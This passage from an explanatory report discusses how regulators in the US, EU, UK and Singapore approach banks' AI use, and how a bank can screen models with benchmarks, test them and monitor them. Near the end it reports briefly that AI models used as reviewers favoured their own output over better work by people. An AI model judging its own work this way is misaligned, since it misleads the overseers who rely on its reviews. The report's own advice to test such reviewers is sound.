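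Bank examiners began looking at AI before the gap had closed. In June 2026, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

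The OCC followed on November 4 with a framework for its own examiners, announced in its *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance left out. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

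The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. The OCC (2026) suggests that a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much the system can do on its own, and how closely people oversee it. The system's technical sophistication matters less. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

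This is close to the opposite of SuperCLUE-Fin's approach, which grades a model without considering what the bank will let it do. Here, two models with the same job would start in the same risk class, even if one was graded A+ and the other C. The grade becomes relevant only afterwards, as part of the evidence that the controls are adequate.

The framework has 16 components. The table takes some of them and sets out what a public benchmark could contribute to each.

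| Component | What a public benchmark can contribute | What the firm has to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Scores and typical errors on similar tasks | Results on its own documents, with its own setup |
| Compliance | Results on the right country's rules, if such a test exists | A legal review of the actual use |
| Third-party and vendor risk | A check on the supplier's claims about ability | Contract terms and a review of the supplier's security |
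| Performance monitoring | A rough idea of what to expect at the start | Error rates on live work over time |
| Privacy and data governance | At most, how often a model reveals protected data in a test | Control over where customers' data goes and who can read it |
| Governance and accountability | Nothing | A named person with the authority to stop the system |

A benchmark also helps little with change control, the process by which a firm approves and records changes to a system. If the supplier updates the model in March, a grade from January describes a version the bank no longer uses. The bank needs to know about the update, rerun its own tests, and be able to go back to the old version if the new one does worse.

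### Europe and Singapore

The European Union also regulates by use, but with binding law. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. High-risk systems need risk management, suitable data, technical records, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. Before using a credit-scoring system, a bank must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring.

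A public benchmark could help support a claim about accuracy, but only if it tested lending decisions on people like the bank's applicants. An extraction score doesn't measure whether a system turns down reliable borrowers from one group more often than from another.

The UK has relied on its existing rules instead of passing a law specific to AI in finance. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority set out principles for managing model risk in a 2023 statement, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The principles apply to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. They cover governance, development, independent validation, classifying models by risk, and limiting the damage when a model performs poorly. UK rules also make named senior managers accountable for their areas of a firm, and a manager can't hand that responsibility to a supplier or to the publisher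 of a ranking.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on managing AI risk. Under these, financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and judge each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Impact and reliance depend on how the institution uses the system, which no model ranking can measure.

### The case for benchmarks as a screen

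A benchmark can't prove that a system is ready for use, but it can be very good at ruling one out. A model that gives wrong answers when given the right page will hardly do better when it also has to find the page. Fin-R1 scored 3.3% on Fin-RATE's cross-company questions, so a firm that compares companies' filings could safely have excluded it.

Public benchmarks are also cheap to use. Rankings are free to read, and Vals AI lists Claude Fable 5.2's cost on Finance Agent v2.1 as $4.83 per question, so running 450 questions would cost about $2,200. Because every model is given the same questions, a firm can compare suppliers without relying on their sales material.

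Hudson gives several practical reasons why a bank can't test every candidate in-house. Each supplier needs security checks, developers release models faster than a bank can evaluate them, writing questions that separate strong models takes expertise, and the questions go out of date as products and regulations change. These are good arguments for using public scores to make a shortlist.

Screening can exclude a good model because of a fault in the test. This probably explains Gemini 2.5 Pro's zero on event extraction in CNFinBench, so a firm should read some of the replies before it rejects an otherwise strong model for one terrible score. The whole benchmark may also be poor. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, judged three to be flawed, and couldn't reach a verdict on the other four because information was missing.

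The second is to make the cut too fine. Excluding models that fail badly on an essential skill makes sense, but choosing the top three from a group whose scores are within each other's margins of error is close to choosing at random. Minimum levels for critical skills, which Hudson recommends, avoid this if the firm sets them low and keeps every affordable model that passes.

### From a shortlist to daily use

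The next step is for the firm to build its own test set. The bank in the invented example could draw a few hundred documents at random from last year's work and have two experts agree on the correct answers. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate but contains few rare cases, so the bank should add a group of documents where a mistake would be expensive and report those results separately. It should also set some documents aside until the end, because staff who adjust the model's instructions after seeing every error will eventually fit them to the test.

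The bank should run this test on models through the software it intends to use. Its staff should also do some of the same documents, without seeing the models' answers, so that the bank can compare a model's 95% score with theirs.

The size of a test limits what it can show about serious errors. If a system makes no serious errors on *n* independent items, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A clean result on 300 documents is compatible with a serious error in one document out of 100, which would be 100 a month for this bank. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take a clean result on about 3,000 documents. Few firms can mark that many for each model and each update, so for the most serious errors they will usually have to rely on human checks or limits on what the system may do.

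The next step is a trial alongside staff. At first, the model can process live documents while employees do the job as usual, with none of its output reaching a customer. Each disagreement reveals an error by the model or an employee. The trial also turns up material that nobody thought to include in the test set, such as a new form from a partner bank.

Employees can then start to work from the model's output, and the bank can measure how well they review it, for example by slipping known errors into the documents and counting how many they catch. If they catch 90 out of 100, the margin of error is about six points either way. The bank should then expect between 20 and 80 errors a month to get through, instead of 50. The test is worth repeating after a few months, because people tend to check less carefully when a system is nearly always right.

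A second model can do the reviewing, but its reviews need their own test, because in Epoch's November round models chose their own output over better work by people.

The bank has to keep measuring accuracy after launch. Suppose experts fully check a random 200 documents each month. At 95% accuracy, they should find about 10 with errors. If accuracy falls to 90%, they should find about 20. If the bank investigates whenever they find 17 or more, it would detect this fall in the first month about 80% of the time, and would have a false alarm only once every three or four years. A smaller fall, to 93%, would usually take several months to detect. The bank can shorten the delay by checking more documents, especially after a supplier changes the model or the bank changes its instructions.

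The system also needs a fallback. If the alarm goes off, someone has to decide whether to switch the system off, and if they do, the bank has to process that month's 10,000 documents without it. A bank that moved all its reviewers to other jobs after a successful trial may be unable to do this.
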